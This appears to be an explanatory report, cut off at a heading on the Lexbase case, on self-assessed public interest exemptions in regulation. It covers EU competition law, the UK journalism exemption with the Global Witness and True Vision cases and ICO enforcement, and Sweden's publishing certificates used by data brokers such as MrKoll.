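# Self-Assessed Public Interest Exemptions in Technology Regulation: Abuse, Enforcement and Challenge

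## What a self-assessed exemption is and who checks it

A British newspaper that holds personal data about a politician would normally have to show it to them on request. The newspaper may refuse if the editor reasonably believes that publishing the story is in the public interest and that answering the request would be incompatible with the journalism. The editor makes this decision without prior approval, and a regulator or judge reviews it afterwards if somebody complains.

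A self-assessed exemption takes effect without prior approval, as soon as the person, company or public body bound by a rule concludes that the exemption applies. Legislators justify such exemptions by the public interest they serve, such as free expression, scientific knowledge or public safety. Data protection laws contain them for journalism and research. American food law lets a manufacturer decide for itself that an ingredient is safe, the EU's AI Act lets some developers decide that certain duties do not apply to their product, and AI companies judge under their own safety policies whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. In all these cases, any outside review begins only after someone has used the exemption.

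The alternative is an exemption that a regulator grants in advance. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) compares the two approaches in competition law. EU law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits meet set conditions. Under what the Commission called an authorisation system, the ban applies until a public authority lifts it, so the agreement is void while the companies wait. Under a "directly applicable exception", the ban does not apply to an agreement that meets the conditions, so the agreement is valid from the day the companies conclude it. If they misjudge the conditions, they are breaking the law from that same day.

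Management-based regulation is a related idea with a larger literature. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the term for rules that require a firm to plan how it will control its own risks but leave the plan's content largely to the firm. For example, American meat plants must write a food safety plan, which they can use without official approval, though inspectors can later find it inadequate. Although management-based regulation adds a duty rather than removing one, the findings about it also apply to self-assessed exemptions, because both leave a judgment with the party that knows most about the facts and gains most from a favourable answer.

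### Why legislators choose it

The best documented reason for letting companies assess themselves is the volume of cases. From 1962, companies that wanted an exemption from EU competition rules had to notify their agreements to the European Commission for authorisation. By 1967 the Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases. For each formal exemption, it had to publish a notice in every official language (eleven by 1999), consult a committee of national authorities, and publish the decision in every language. Only about 6% of the cases it closed ended in a formal decision. It handled more than 90% of notifications informally, by sending a letter of reassurance or filing them away.

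The backlog was arguably less serious than the system's failure to reveal the worst infringements, which, in the Commission's words, "are almost never notified". Members of a price-fixing cartel, for example, do not notify the regulator of it. Officials spent their time on agreements that companies were willing to show them, and only 13% of new cases between 1988 and 1998 began on the Commission's own initiative. Some companies also notified an agreement to stall a case against them in a national court. In 2002 the EU's member governments abolished notification through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), under which an agreement that meets the conditions is lawful, "no prior decision to that effect being required". *Four Years of Self-Assessment under Regulation 1* (Lugard and van Es, 2008) describes the aim as freeing the Commission to pursue and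 punish abuses.

The Commission was arguing for its own reform, so it had a reason to stress the old system's faults. It did concede that prior approval had been right in 1962, when few companies, courts or officials knew what the rules meant. It based its case for change partly on 35 years of decisions that had made the law predictable. That part of the argument does not apply to a rule in its first years.

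Speed also matters, because companies can often tolerate a delay of months, but that is often too long for a news story or a study of an epidemic. Under the old competition rules, an exemption could apply no earlier than the date of notification, so a company that had not filed had no protection.

For journalism and science, a deeper objection to prior approval is that the office granting it would decide which stories count as journalism and which inquiries count as research, which would amount to licensing. The Court of Appeal's *Stunt v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (2018), a data protection case against the publisher of the Daily Mail, contains the relevant passages of the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The directive's drafters accepted that privacy and free expression would conflict and that the law would need exemptions to settle the conflict. The passages do not specify who should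 apply those exemptions. The case for leaving that to the publisher comes from the older fear of a state that approves news before the public can read it.

The regulatory scholars Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm usually understands its own risks, and how to control them, better than any official. They find management-based regulation most promising where firms differ widely and government cannot easily measure the results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI, which they consider too varied and too changeable for fixed rules. They still want regulators to be able to see a firm's records and outside auditors to check its procedures. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm that discovers a costly problem has a reason to hide it, and conclude that management-based regulation succeeds only if government can make evasion more likely to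 be detected or more expensive when it is. Access alone does not achieve this. American inspectors were in every meat plant under the new rules, but a 2002 audit by the General Accounting Office found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

### Five questions to ask of any exemption

Asking the same five questions about each self-assessed exemption shows how they differ. EU competition law since 2004 serves as a worked example.

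| Question | What the answer settles | EU competition law since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Whose judgment puts the exemption into effect | The companies that make the agreement |
| By what test? | What a reviewer will ask later | Whether the agreement really meets the conditions in the treaty |
| Whom must the party tell? | Whether anyone outside knows that there is a judgment to review | Nobody, though companies may seek informal guidance on novel points |
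| Who can challenge it? | Where a doubt can go | The Commission, national authorities and national courts, acting on their own initiative, on a complaint or in a lawsuit |
| What does a wrong answer cost? | Whether care pays | A void agreement, an order to stop, fines, and damages to those it harmed |

The third row looks alarming beside the others, and the Council responded to it by granting the Commission investigative powers. Its officials may demand documents, interview people who hold useful information, seal premises during an inspection and, with a judge's permission, search private homes. If a legislature drops the duty to notify without granting comparable powers, outsiders may never learn that a party has made a judgment. In the cases that follow, a judgment is contestable only if someone outside can learn of it, see the reasons, dispute them and obtain a remedy.

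### Four tests, from lenient to strict

Suppose a local news website prints a councillor's home address in a story about a planning dispute. The editor thought readers needed the address to see that the councillor lived beside the site. A judge weighs everything and concludes that the street name would have been enough, but accepts that a sensible editor could have disagreed.

Under the most lenient test, a party only needs to hold a certain status or certificate. The leading example is Sweden's publishing certificate, which gives a website constitutional protection as a publisher. If a website has the certificate, the judge does not consider whether it was justified in publishing someone's address. The authority may have checked the publisher when it issued the certificate, but it did not check the particular story.

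Under a test of sincere belief, the website is exempt because the editor did think the address mattered, and would be even if that belief were foolish. Such claims are hard to disprove because they depend on evidence of what the editor thought.

The reasonable belief test, which the United Kingdom applies to journalism, requires that the party held the belief and that a reasonable person could have held it. The website is exempt under this test too, because the judge accepts that a sensible editor could have disagreed with her.

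Under an objective test, such as the one used in competition law, the reviewer decides whether the exemption applies, whatever the party believed. If the judge thinks the street name was enough, the website loses.

The difference between a reasonable belief and an objective test became a matter of dispute in Britain after Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry into the press. The Open Rights Group's *Leveson Report/Recommendations* reproduces his proposal to keep the publisher's reasonable belief as a condition and to add another, that "objectively" the public interest in publication should outweigh the likely interference with privacy. The added condition would have let courts, rather than publishers, make the final decision on that balance.

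The reasonable belief test is harder to meet than an objective test in one respect, because it requires an actual belief. An editor who printed the address without considering whether it was justified fails the reasonable belief test, but passes an objective test if a judge finds the publication justified. A party relying on reasonable belief therefore benefits from thinking the matter through beforehand.

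The tests are also based on the assumption that somebody other than the regulated party wrote them. In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. The assumption fails here because the developer both writes the test and applies it.

### Who has to prove it

The test for an exemption sets out what the reviewer should look for, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. This happens often with self-assessed exemptions, because most of the evidence is either in the regulated party's own files or was never recorded.

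Under Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's 2002 regulation, whoever alleges a breach of the competition rules must prove it, and a company that invokes the exemption must prove that it meets the conditions. British data protection law is similar. Writing about the earlier 1998 Act, the barrister Hugh Tomlinson (Tomlinson (2017), in *The “Journalism Exemption” in the Data Protection Act*) argued that the ordinary rules apply to the media by default and that a publisher must show that the exemption applies on the facts of each case. The current code of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has the same effect. According to the ICO's *Apply the journalism exemption*, a publisher must form a reasonable belief and "be able to demonstrate" it.

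Who bears the burden of proof affects what parties do long before any dispute. If the regulator bears it, a company benefits from having no record of why it thought itself exempt, and its lawyers have a reason to advise against writing one. If the company bears it, the lack of a record defeats its claim, so its lawyers will ask for a dated memorandum.

Kalintiri's *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU* describes the competition provision in its subtitle as a "clear" rule with "not-so-clear implications". One complication is that the Council's regulation did not change national rules on how strong the proof must be, or the duty of authorities and courts to establish the relevant facts. A company may therefore bear the burden of proof in two countries and face a noticeably harder task in one of them.

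### When an unfounded claim pays

For a party that calculates, an unfounded claim is worth making when its benefit exceeds the chance of detection, times the chance of losing once detected, times the penalty:

benefit > chance of detection × chance of losing × penalty

In a hypothetical case, a company saves €200,000 by claiming an exemption for which it does not qualify. The chance that anyone notices is 10%, the chance that the company then loses is 50%, and the penalty is €2 million. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × €2 million, or €100,000, so the claim leaves the company €100,000 ahead on average. Raising the penalty to €4 million, twenty times what the company saved, would remove the gain. So would doubling the chance of detection to 20% while keeping the penalty at €2 million.

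The answers to the five questions affect each part of this calculation. A duty to tell someone and a wide class of possible challengers both raise the chance of detection. A strict test, with the burden of proof on the party, raises the chance of losing. The penalty has to include every consequence of losing, from fines and damages to embarrassment, and it can be close to nothing. If the worst outcome is an order to comply from now on, the party keeps what it has already gained, and better detection barely changes the result.

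Many parties do not calculate in this way, and some have their own reasons to behave well. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of food companies, which will not stay in business long if customers know that their products cause illness. They add that contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, which weakens this incentive where the public depends on it.

### Why enforcement records understate abuse

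The figures needed for the formula are rarely known, and a count of decided cases is a poor substitute. In another invented example, regulated parties claim an exemption 1,000 times in a year, and 100 of the claims are unfounded. Five of the 100 are noticed. Two of those end in a decision against the party, and the other three settle, lapse or stall. Someone counting published decisions would put the rate of unfounded claims at 0.2%, when it is actually 10%.

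A small number of decisions may mean that abuse goes unseen or that most claims are sound, and the number alone does not show which. If only four of the 1,000 claims in the example were unfounded, and the regulator caught and decided half of them, the record would again contain two decisions.

A random sample could distinguish the two situations. If an auditor examined 100 randomly chosen claims, about ten would turn out to be unfounded in the first situation and most likely none in the second. But an auditor can sample only from a list, and no list exists where parties need not tell anyone that they have used an exemption. Even a very long list can mislead if the parties compile it themselves. The Commission's 37,450 cases under the old competition system included only what companies chose to submit, and the cartels submitted nothing.

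### The opposite error

The risk of a lawsuit may deter a party from using an exemption it qualifies for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small publisher expects to gain €20,000 from an investigation that the exemption fully covers. There is a 30% chance that the subject sues. If so, the publisher will spend €40,000 on its defence that it cannot recover, and there is a 10% chance that the court wrongly awards €500,000 against it. The expected cost is 0.30 × (€40,000 + €50,000), or €27,000, which exceeds the expected gain, so the publisher drops the story. More than half of that expected cost comes from the small chance of a wrong judgment.

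Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when this happens. Let x stand for how far a party pushes, say the amount of private detail in an article. B(x) is the party's benefit, L(x) is the harm to others, and x* is the level that is best for society, where a little more detail would add as much harm as benefit. The law uses a vague word such as "reasonable", so the party does not know where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the probability that the court draws it below x, which makes the party liable for the whole harm. The party's expected gain is then B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* the gain from pushing slightly further is

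[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where the prime marks the rate of change. The term before the minus sign is the temptation to go too far, which exists because the party may escape liability altogether. The term after it is the reason to hold back: each small retreat improves the odds of paying nothing. If F(x*) is 0.3, L′(x*) is 10, F′(x*) is 0.05 and L(x*) is 100 (all invented), the sum is 7 − 5, and the party pushes too far. Raise the total harm L(x*) to 200 and the sum becomes 7 − 10. Now the party stops short of what would be best for everyone.

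This result weakens the case for simply raising penalties. Economists have traditionally advised multiplying a penalty by one over the probability of punishment, the same logic behind the €4 million above. Calfee and Craswell show that this advice holds only in special cases, mainly when a party just over the line pays only for the harm beyond it. If that party must pay for the full harm, the right multiplier is smaller and can fall below one. Their model also assumes that parties are indifferent to risk. A freelance reporter or university researcher who could not survive one lost case will presumably hold back further than the model predicts.

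Nobody can tell from case files how common such caution is, because a story that never ran produces no complaint. The worry comes up whenever someone proposes to narrow an exemption. When Leveson recommended giving people more access to the data that journalists hold on them, the Information Commissioner's response mentioned "legitimate concerns about the 'chilling effect'" on investigative journalism (quoted in Inforrm, 2013). He was predicting an effect, not claiming to have measured one, and he left Parliament to decide the balance.

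Guidance is a milder remedy, but it brings back some of the official review that self-assessment was meant to abolish. Under the old competition system, the European Commission sent out 150 to 200 "comfort letters" a year, telling companies that their agreements looked acceptable. The letters were quick and companies liked them, but they did not bind national courts. The Commission also rarely published a notice before sending one, so rivals harmed by the agreement usually had no chance to object.

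## The United Kingdom's journalism exemption

Article 85 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires countries to exempt journalism, along with academic, artistic and literary work, from much of the regulation where this is necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information. Each country chooses its own exemptions, according to *The journalistic exemption*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and its exemption for journalism is in Schedule 2, paragraph 26 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018).

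### The steps a publisher must go through

To claim the exemption, the publisher must be using the data for a journalistic purpose. The Act does not define journalism. The ICO advises publishers to read the word broadly, much as the EU's Court of Justice does when it refers to disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public. But in 2018 the High Court held that Google did not run its search engine for the purposes of journalism, because journalism is not the same as communication. The ICO looks at how much editorial control a site exerts over comments and other material from readers.

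The publisher must also be acting with a view to publication. This covers everything a reporter gathers for a story, including what never appears in it. In 2002, when the model Naomi Campbell sued the publisher of the Daily Mirror, the Court of Appeal held that the protection continues after publication. The court thought it "totally illogical" to exempt a newspaper while it prepared a story and then expose it to claims as soon as the story came out.

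The publisher must reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest. In deciding this, it must take into account the special importance of free expression and have regard to any of the three codes listed in the Act that are relevant: the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, the regulator Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, and the Editors' Code of Practice, which the press writes for itself.

Finally, the publisher must reasonably believe that complying with a given duty would be incompatible with its journalism. It must consider each duty separately, because the exemption removes duties only "to the extent" that the belief is reasonable. A reporter who films undercover cannot tell the subject about the camera, but she may still be able to delete footage she does not need. The ICO accepts that compliance can be incompatible with journalism even when it is possible, if it would harm the story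 badly enough.

Some duties remain whatever the publisher believes. It must register with the ICO, keep personal data secure, respect people's objections to direct marketing and their rights over automated decisions, and compensate those it harms by breaking the law. It must also be able to show that it complies, so it needs reasons it can produce later. A newspaper must protect its files properly against hackers, for example, although if they are stolen, the exemption may excuse it from telling the people named in them.

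### Global Witness: a campaign group that qualified

The campaign group Global Witness investigates corruption in the trade in natural resources. From 2012 it published reports alleging that BSG Resources, a company associated with the diamond billionaire Beny Steinmetz, had used bribery to obtain rights to a vast iron ore deposit in Guinea. The company denied corruption. Steinmetz and three other people connected with the company asked Global Witness for the personal data it held on them, and sued under the Data Protection Act 1998, the predecessor of the 2018 Act. They also wanted Global Witness to stop using the data, correct it and pay compensation. Steinmetz argued that he was so close to the company that any information about it was his personal data.

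The High Court paused the case so that the ICO could consider whether Global Witness was doing journalism. The ICO had concluded in August 2013 that Global Witness had probably broken the law in handling Steinmetz's request. In a letter of 15 December 2014, quoted in Inforrm's *ICO backs Global Witness in data protection battle* (2014), the ICO reversed that view in light of new information.

Panopticon's *Campaigning journalism is still journalism* (2014) sets out the ICO's reasoning, though the blog belongs to the barristers' chambers that represented Global Witness. The ICO accepted that publishing as part of a campaign could be journalism, provided the group did not also use the same data directly for other purposes, such as selling services. Global Witness had already published articles on the Guinea affair and meant to publish more. The ICO asked only whether Global Witness reasonably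 believed that publication was in the public interest, and readily found that it did, because the allegations were serious and the data concerned people's professional lives. It also accepted that answering the requests would have warned the subjects where the investigation was heading, and that sources might have lost confidence that the group could protect them.

An investigator at Global Witness welcomed a decision that "defines journalists by what they do, not whom they work for". Information Rights and Wrongs' *Are we all journalists?* (2014), a post on a specialist blog, asked whether people would be as pleased if a fascist group claimed the exemption for publishing private information about anti-fascist campaigners. Such a group might well show that it was disclosing information to the public, but it would probably fail to show a reasonable belief that publication was in the public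 interest and a reasonable belief about each duty it ignored. If journalism is defined broadly, most unjustified claims therefore have to be rejected on these two beliefs.

The 2018 Act widened eligibility further by dropping the requirement that data be processed "only" for journalism, art or literature. According to the ICO's *Data protection and journalism code of practice*, a campaign group can now use the same personal information for both journalism and campaigning.

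### True Vision: cameras in a maternity clinic

True Vision Productions, a television company known for sensitive films about social issues, made *Child of Mine*, a Channel 4 documentary about stillbirth. Its director, Brian Woods, wanted to show the moment when a mother who had noticed something wrong learned that her baby had died. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *True Vision Productions Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2021), in 2017 the company fitted fixed cameras and microphones in all but one of the examination rooms at a walk-in clinic at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, and recorded there for four months.

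Nobody could watch a recording without the patient's consent, and the system deleted unwatched recordings after 72 hours. The clinic's staff supported the film but refused to hand out notices or switch the equipment on and off. They also advised that telling a mother the real purpose of the cameras might alert her to the possibility that her baby had died. The company put notices beside the cameras and a letter in the waiting room. The tribunal found that frightened women were unlikely to read them and would probably assume the cameras were for security.

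The recording stopped when the national press reported it, and the publicity prompted the ICO to investigate. In April 2019 the ICO fined the company £120,000 under the 1998 Act, which applied because the filming predated the new law. Woods had argued that asking for consent would distress patients. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the ICO's reply that the filming itself would distress them, and that keeping them unaware of it did not make it less distressing.

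The company appealed. Neither side disputed that the film was journalism or that Woods reasonably believed it was in the public interest. Judge Edward Jacobs said that neither the ICO nor the tribunal should substitute its own view of what programme to make or what evidence to gather, or act as an arbiter of taste. He therefore left the decision to film the moment of diagnosis to Woods. He also rejected the ICO's argument that a good film did not need that footage, according to a case note by 5RB, the chambers of one of the company's barristers.

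The remaining question was whether Woods reasonably believed that compliance was incompatible with the film. Woods had never thought about data protection law, and the ICO's barrister argued that he had therefore not formed the necessary belief. The judge disagreed because Woods had considered the matters the law would have directed him to: the mothers' privacy, their consent to any viewing, the need for a room without cameras, and the medical advice. A publisher can therefore hold the required belief without having heard of the exemption, provided it has considered the relevant matters.

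The judge then considered each duty separately. He found Woods's belief about consent reasonable, because nobody could explain the filming properly to a mother without hinting at a stillbirth, and the clinicians would not allow that. He found Woods's belief about fairness unreasonable, and decided that reasonable people could not have disagreed on this point. With hand-held cameras, every mother would at least have known that someone was filming her. The company could have hired more people, concentrated on the evenings, when most mothers came, and filmed over a longer period. In his view, Woods had gone wrong by thinking only of the footage the film would use, when the company was also collecting far more that it would never use.

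The judge cut the penalty to £20,000, or £18,000 if the company paid within a month. The ICO's own barrister no longer defended the original figure, and suggested between £10,000 and £40,000 in view of the company's accounts and the pandemic. The judge gave the company credit because the breach was not deliberate and nobody had come to harm, but was surprised that a producer with Woods's experience did not know the law applied. The First-tier Tribunal's *Supplementary reasons for decision* (2021) adds that the breach was serious because the company had recorded intimate data indiscriminately. Reed Smith attributes the reduction to the ICO's mistake about consent rather than to the reasons the judge gave.

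The judge accepted that hand-held cameras would have cost more but gave no estimate, so it is unclear whether the penalty exceeded what the company saved. The decision is a weak precedent because it binds only the two parties. The ICO had asked for guidance on applying the exemption, but the judge refused to give any.

### Limits on the regulator

The ICO has narrower powers over journalism than over other uses of personal data. The Leveson Inquiry's *Issues about the legal framework* describes the restrictions in the 1998 Act. Once a publisher claimed to be using data for journalism, the Commissioner could not ordinarily demand information from it or order it to change its conduct. Courts had to pause claims over unpublished stories until the Commissioner had decided whether the data were really for journalism. The Commissioner could request information to settle that question, but only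 if somebody had complained or a lawsuit had begun. The publisher could appeal against the request, the decision and any order that followed.

Lord Justice Leveson called these obstacles "near-insuperable" in practice. He complained that nobody could find out whether a particular activity fell inside the exemption, which made its boundaries meaningless, though he did not object to journalists having one. The barrister Philip Coppel argued to him that the law left journalists to judge the balance between privacy and free expression themselves, on facts that only they knew. Even a successful claimant might gain little. Coppel mentioned an award of £50 to the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones.

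The inquiry also criticised the regulator. Christopher Graham, then the Information Commissioner, told it that his own judgment about the public interest was not what counted. Leveson replied that it was still for the Commissioner to consider, case by case, whether a journalist's belief was reasonable. He found little evidence that the ICO had been willing to test the powers it had.

The Leveson Inquiry's *Summary of recommendations* proposed repealing the special procedures and narrowing the exemption to data necessary for publication. It also proposed removing the special weight for free expression and requiring an objective balance between publication and privacy. Parliament did not adopt these changes to the test, and the 2018 Act still relies on the publisher's reasonable belief and gives free expression special importance. Courts must still pause some claims, and the ICO now needs a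 court's permission before it can fine anyone for processing data for journalism.

Parliament told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to write a code for journalism and to review the industry's compliance, first after four years and then every five years. The Cambridge law professor David Erdos explains in *A Clear Oversight?* (2024) that Parliament gave the ICO powers for these reviews that it lacks in ordinary journalism cases. The ICO can demand information at 24 hours' notice and inspect a publisher's work on site. The government had offered the reviews instead of another public inquiry into past press misconduct.

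### The code and the editors' objection

The code came into force in February 2024. It uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice that the ICO recommends. The amount of evidence a publisher needs to demonstrate its belief depends on the risk. The ICO suggests that publishers set a policy on who makes these decisions and keep a record of each one, which they may write afterwards. Publishers must assess the risks of intrusive methods such as covert surveillance, but one assessment can cover many stories.

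A publisher need not keep records of its reasoning, but without them it may struggle to prove what it believed. In *Sicri v Associated Newspapers*, a 2020 privacy case, the High Court looked for evidence that the publisher had reasonably believed that identifying the claimant served the public interest. It found no documents about this, and no reliable evidence that anyone had discussed it. The judge accepted that such decisions need not be formal or written down, but said that a publisher may find it hard to demonstrate a belief if there is no record and nobody can remember forming it.

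The press feared that regulators would punish poor paperwork. The News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, pointed out in *NMA Calls For New ICO Journalism Guidance To Protect Freedom Of Expression* (2019) that small local papers lack the layers of editors and lawyers to document decisions. It warned that a publisher could face heavy sanctions "merely for some failure to record its decision-making". In 2022 the editors of the Daily Telegraph, The Times and the Daily Mail wrote to the government that the ICO's draft journalism code "undermines the very basis of journalism", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Slams Editors Journalism Code*. They feared that the ICO would in effect become a press regulator. They argued, as quoted in InPublishing's *UK editors call on government to act swiftly on ICO proposals*, that a large news site publishes hundreds of stories a day and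 that each requires decisions about different facts. They asked ministers to exempt journalism from data protection law altogether. Their concern about regulators has some basis abroad, where authorities have used data protection law against reporters.

John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, replied that Parliament had decided to keep the press within data protection law after the Leveson Inquiry and told the ICO to write the code (DataGuidance's *ICO responds to criticism of draft Data Protection and Journalism Code*). The ICO also responds to the charge of second-guessing in its notes to the code, which state that neither the ICO nor a judge may lightly disregard an editor's decision or replace it with their own. A publisher does not have to prove that publication was in the public interest, and "different views may both be reasonable". An editor loses only if no reasonable person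 could have held that belief.

*True Vision* offers some support to each side. The judge left the choice of subject to Woods and accepted his belief without any paperwork on data protection, so the company did not lose for lack of a record. But although the judge said it was not his function to substitute his own view of the methods used to gather evidence, he decided the case on the choice of camera. Reed Smith points out that other successful hospital programmes have used only fixed cameras, and that the tribunal did not discuss industry practice. An editor could take this as evidence that reasonable producers disagreed. The best answer is that the clinic's patients did not know they were being recorded, whereas patients in those other programmes may have known. Even so, a judge who asks whether a less intrusive method was available will sometimes come close to making the editor's decision.

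### One fine and one review

According to 5RB, the £120,000 penalty against True Vision was the only fine the ICO imposed on a media organisation under the 1998 Act. The ICO reported no enforcement action over journalism in the first four years of the new law, from May 2018 to May 2022. The True Vision fine fell within that period but presumably did not count because it concerned filming covered by the older Act.

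The lack of enforcement does not show that complaints were rare or unfounded. The ICO received 488 complaints about journalism between February 2020 and March 2022, 0.7% of all its complaints. In November 2024 somebody asked under freedom of information law how many of these had led the ICO to find an infringement. The ICO (2024) replied that it could not say, because it had deleted the cases under its retention policy.

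The ICO has completed one review of journalism, which the government published in March 2024. The review took 18 months, and Erdos shows that the ICO used none of the special powers. It relied mainly on complaint figures that press and broadcasting regulators had already published, and on two voluntary surveys that drew 11 responses, one of them from Erdos. Its figures for the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the self-regulatory body for most newspapers, included only the complaints that IPSO investigated. Erdos cites figures from the Press Recognition Panel, a body set up after the Leveson Inquiry, according to which IPSO investigated 6.38% of complaints in 2018 and 0.92% in 2022.

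The ICO's *Processing of personal data for the purposes of journalism* (2024) found no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the ICO also could not determine whether journalism was meeting its legal obligations. Erdos argues that the ICO had a statutory duty to determine this, and that it found little because it collected little evidence. The government's page for the report mentions that the review "found no systemic issues" and had limited engagement from stakeholders, but omits that the ICO was unable to reach a view on compliance.

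There is no comparable official count for the years since May 2022, but the ICO's totals for all sectors give an upper limit for one of them. *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25* (Erdos, 2025) reports that the ICO issued two fines under the UK GDPR and no enforcement notices in the year to March 2025, compared with more than 200 fines each in Germany and Spain. The ICO's formal reprimands fell from 31 to nine. The next review of journalism will cover the period up to 25 May 2027, according to the ICO's *Statutory review of the processing of personal data*.

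## Sweden's publishing certificates and the Lexbase judgment

Some Swedish websites needed only a publishing certificate (utgivningsbevis) to be exempt from data protection law, whereas a British editor needs a reasonable belief to use the journalism exemption. From 2003 websites could apply for a certificate, which gave them constitutional protection that overrode data protection law, whatever they published. Companies that sell home addresses and criminal records used certificates to refuse deletion requests. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this arrangement in a case about Lexbase, a database of Swedish criminal cases.

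### Three conditions, none about journalism

Two constitutional laws protect the media in Sweden. One covers print, and the other, the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, covers broadcasts, recordings and certain websites. Most websites fall outside both. Newspapers, broadcasters, book publishers and news agencies have automatic protection for their online databases, and anyone else can apply to the national media authority for a certificate.

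A complaint by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, quotes the three conditions for a publishing certificate. First, the service must be organised as the law describes, which usually means supplying stored information to the public on request, and it must transmit from Sweden. Second, it must have a qualified responsible editor who has accepted the post. The editor will normally be the only person a court can hold liable for the content. Third, the service's name must not be easily confused with that of another protected service.

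An applicant who meets these conditions gets the certificate. According to IMY (2024), the Swedish data protection authority, the media authority does not examine the database's content or purpose. It could not easily do so, because the constitutional law forbids public bodies to vet material before publication or to block it because of its content.

The certificate also limits legal action after publication. Public bodies may act against an abuse of free expression only as the constitutional law provides. The Chancellor of Justice is the only public prosecutor for such offences. A jury hears the case unless the parties waive it, two-thirds of the jury must vote to convict, and no court can overturn the jury's acquittal. A person listed in a database can bring a private prosecution, usually for defamation. This is difficult when the information is true, because the publisher escapes punishment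 if it shows that disclosure was justified in the circumstances.

One section of Sweden's 2018 law supplementing the GDPR made the certificate decisive for data protection. Under its first paragraph, the GDPR does not apply to the extent that it would conflict with either constitutional law. Its second paragraph removes most of the GDPR's duties for journalism, academic work, art and literature outside the constitutional protection. A data broker with a certificate could therefore escape those duties without doing journalism, whereas a blogger without one had to qualify under the second paragraph.

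### Twenty years of warnings

The government proposed certificates because newcomers to the internet had begun to take part in news and debate, and it saw reason to offer them the same protection as established media. IMY recounts that the constitution committee of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, warned at the time that certificates might in the worst case protect databases that were only registers of people. The Riksdag asked the government to look into this, and the committee that did so concluded, in reports published in 2009 and 2012, that the constitution needed no change.

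A second committee disagreed in 2016 and proposed that ordinary legislation should be able to restrict search services that publish sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or data about criminal offences. The Riksdag accepted the proposal for sensitive data, which took effect in January 2019, but rejected it for criminal offences. It rejected a revised version in the 2021–22 session. Its constitution committee agreed that people had too little protection but thought the proposed limit unsuitable. The legal expert Daniel Westman told the publisher Norstedts Juridik that the European Commission had opened proceedings against Sweden for not fully implementing the GDPR.

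The 2019 exception applies only to sensitive data in a searchable collection, and only where the nature of the service creates a particular risk of improper intrusion into privacy. IMY used it against Verifiera, whose customers could search by name for judgments committing people to psychiatric care or addiction treatment. IMY reprimanded the company and ordered it to stop users from finding such judgments by name, identity number or address. In June 2023 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm held, in a case about sensitive data in a search service, that the GDPR could apply through the exception. It also held that the service was not publishing for journalistic purposes, so Swedish courts could evidently assess purpose where the exception applied.

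### MrKoll and the people it lists

MrKoll is a search site run by Nusvar. Its slogan, in noyb's translation, is "Better control of private individuals". By its own description, the site takes information about people aged 16 or older from public registers, and about 8.4 million of these people are searchable, which is nearly everyone of that age in Sweden. According to noyb's complaint, customers can find information including home addresses, telephone numbers, property values, cars, criminal records and civil lawsuits. Customers do not have to give a reason for searching.

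On 5 October 2023 a man asked MrKoll to remove him from its database. The company refused within hours, saying that the GDPR did not affect a database with a certificate and that it could not permanently remove anyone's data unless the person had a protected identity or a confidentiality marking in the population register.

noyb took the man's case to IMY in 2024. It argued that EU law allows exemptions only where they are necessary for journalism, academic work or art, and that a private person's phone number contributes nothing to public debate. It also objected that the 2019 exception protects only sensitive data. A person's age, address and make of car are not sensitive in the legal sense, but together they could help a burglar choose a target. Because EU law takes precedence over national constitutions, noyb asked IMY to disregard the Swedish provisions itself instead of waiting for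 the Riksdag. noyb's *C077 Nusvar AB*, its web page on the complaint, still listed it as pending more than a year after filing.

The authority had already fined Nusvar €35,000 under a different law, the Credit Information Act, for publishing people's credit histories and criminal convictions without the permission that the Act requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweden Fines Company for Publishing Data Without Permission* (2019). Prior approval worked here where self-assessment had not, because the authority only had to show that the company had no permit.

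The best official evidence of harm comes from the government inquiry that reported on these services in 2024. Publicistklubben (2025), a Swedish association of journalists and publishers, summarises the inquiry's reasons for wanting reform. Criminals use the databases to choose victims for telephone fraud and theft, mainly among the elderly, and to find details of witnesses and public officials to threaten. The databases also make it harder for people with convictions to leave crime and find work. IMY adds that many complainants find the publication deeply offensive and fear that criminals will see that they live alone or own a valuable vehicle.

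noyb makes a graver allegation. It writes that rival gangs reportedly used MrKoll to find out where their opponents lived, and cites a Guardian article of February 2024 that linked Sweden's open records to a wave of bombings. One explosion killed a 24-year-old woman by mistake. noyb does not show that the bombers in that attack used MrKoll.

None of these accounts includes a victim count, and it is hard to separate the search services' contribution from that of the public records they use. Wallin (2025), in *Har lagstiftaren mist koll på EU:s dataskyddskrav?*, a law thesis at Lund University, explains that the companies gather their data under Sweden's principle of public access to official documents. A determined criminal could request some of the same facts from the authorities, but a search service puts them together in seconds. IMY considers that facts which are harmless individually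 can become intrusive when combined into a profile.

### One man's case against Lexbase

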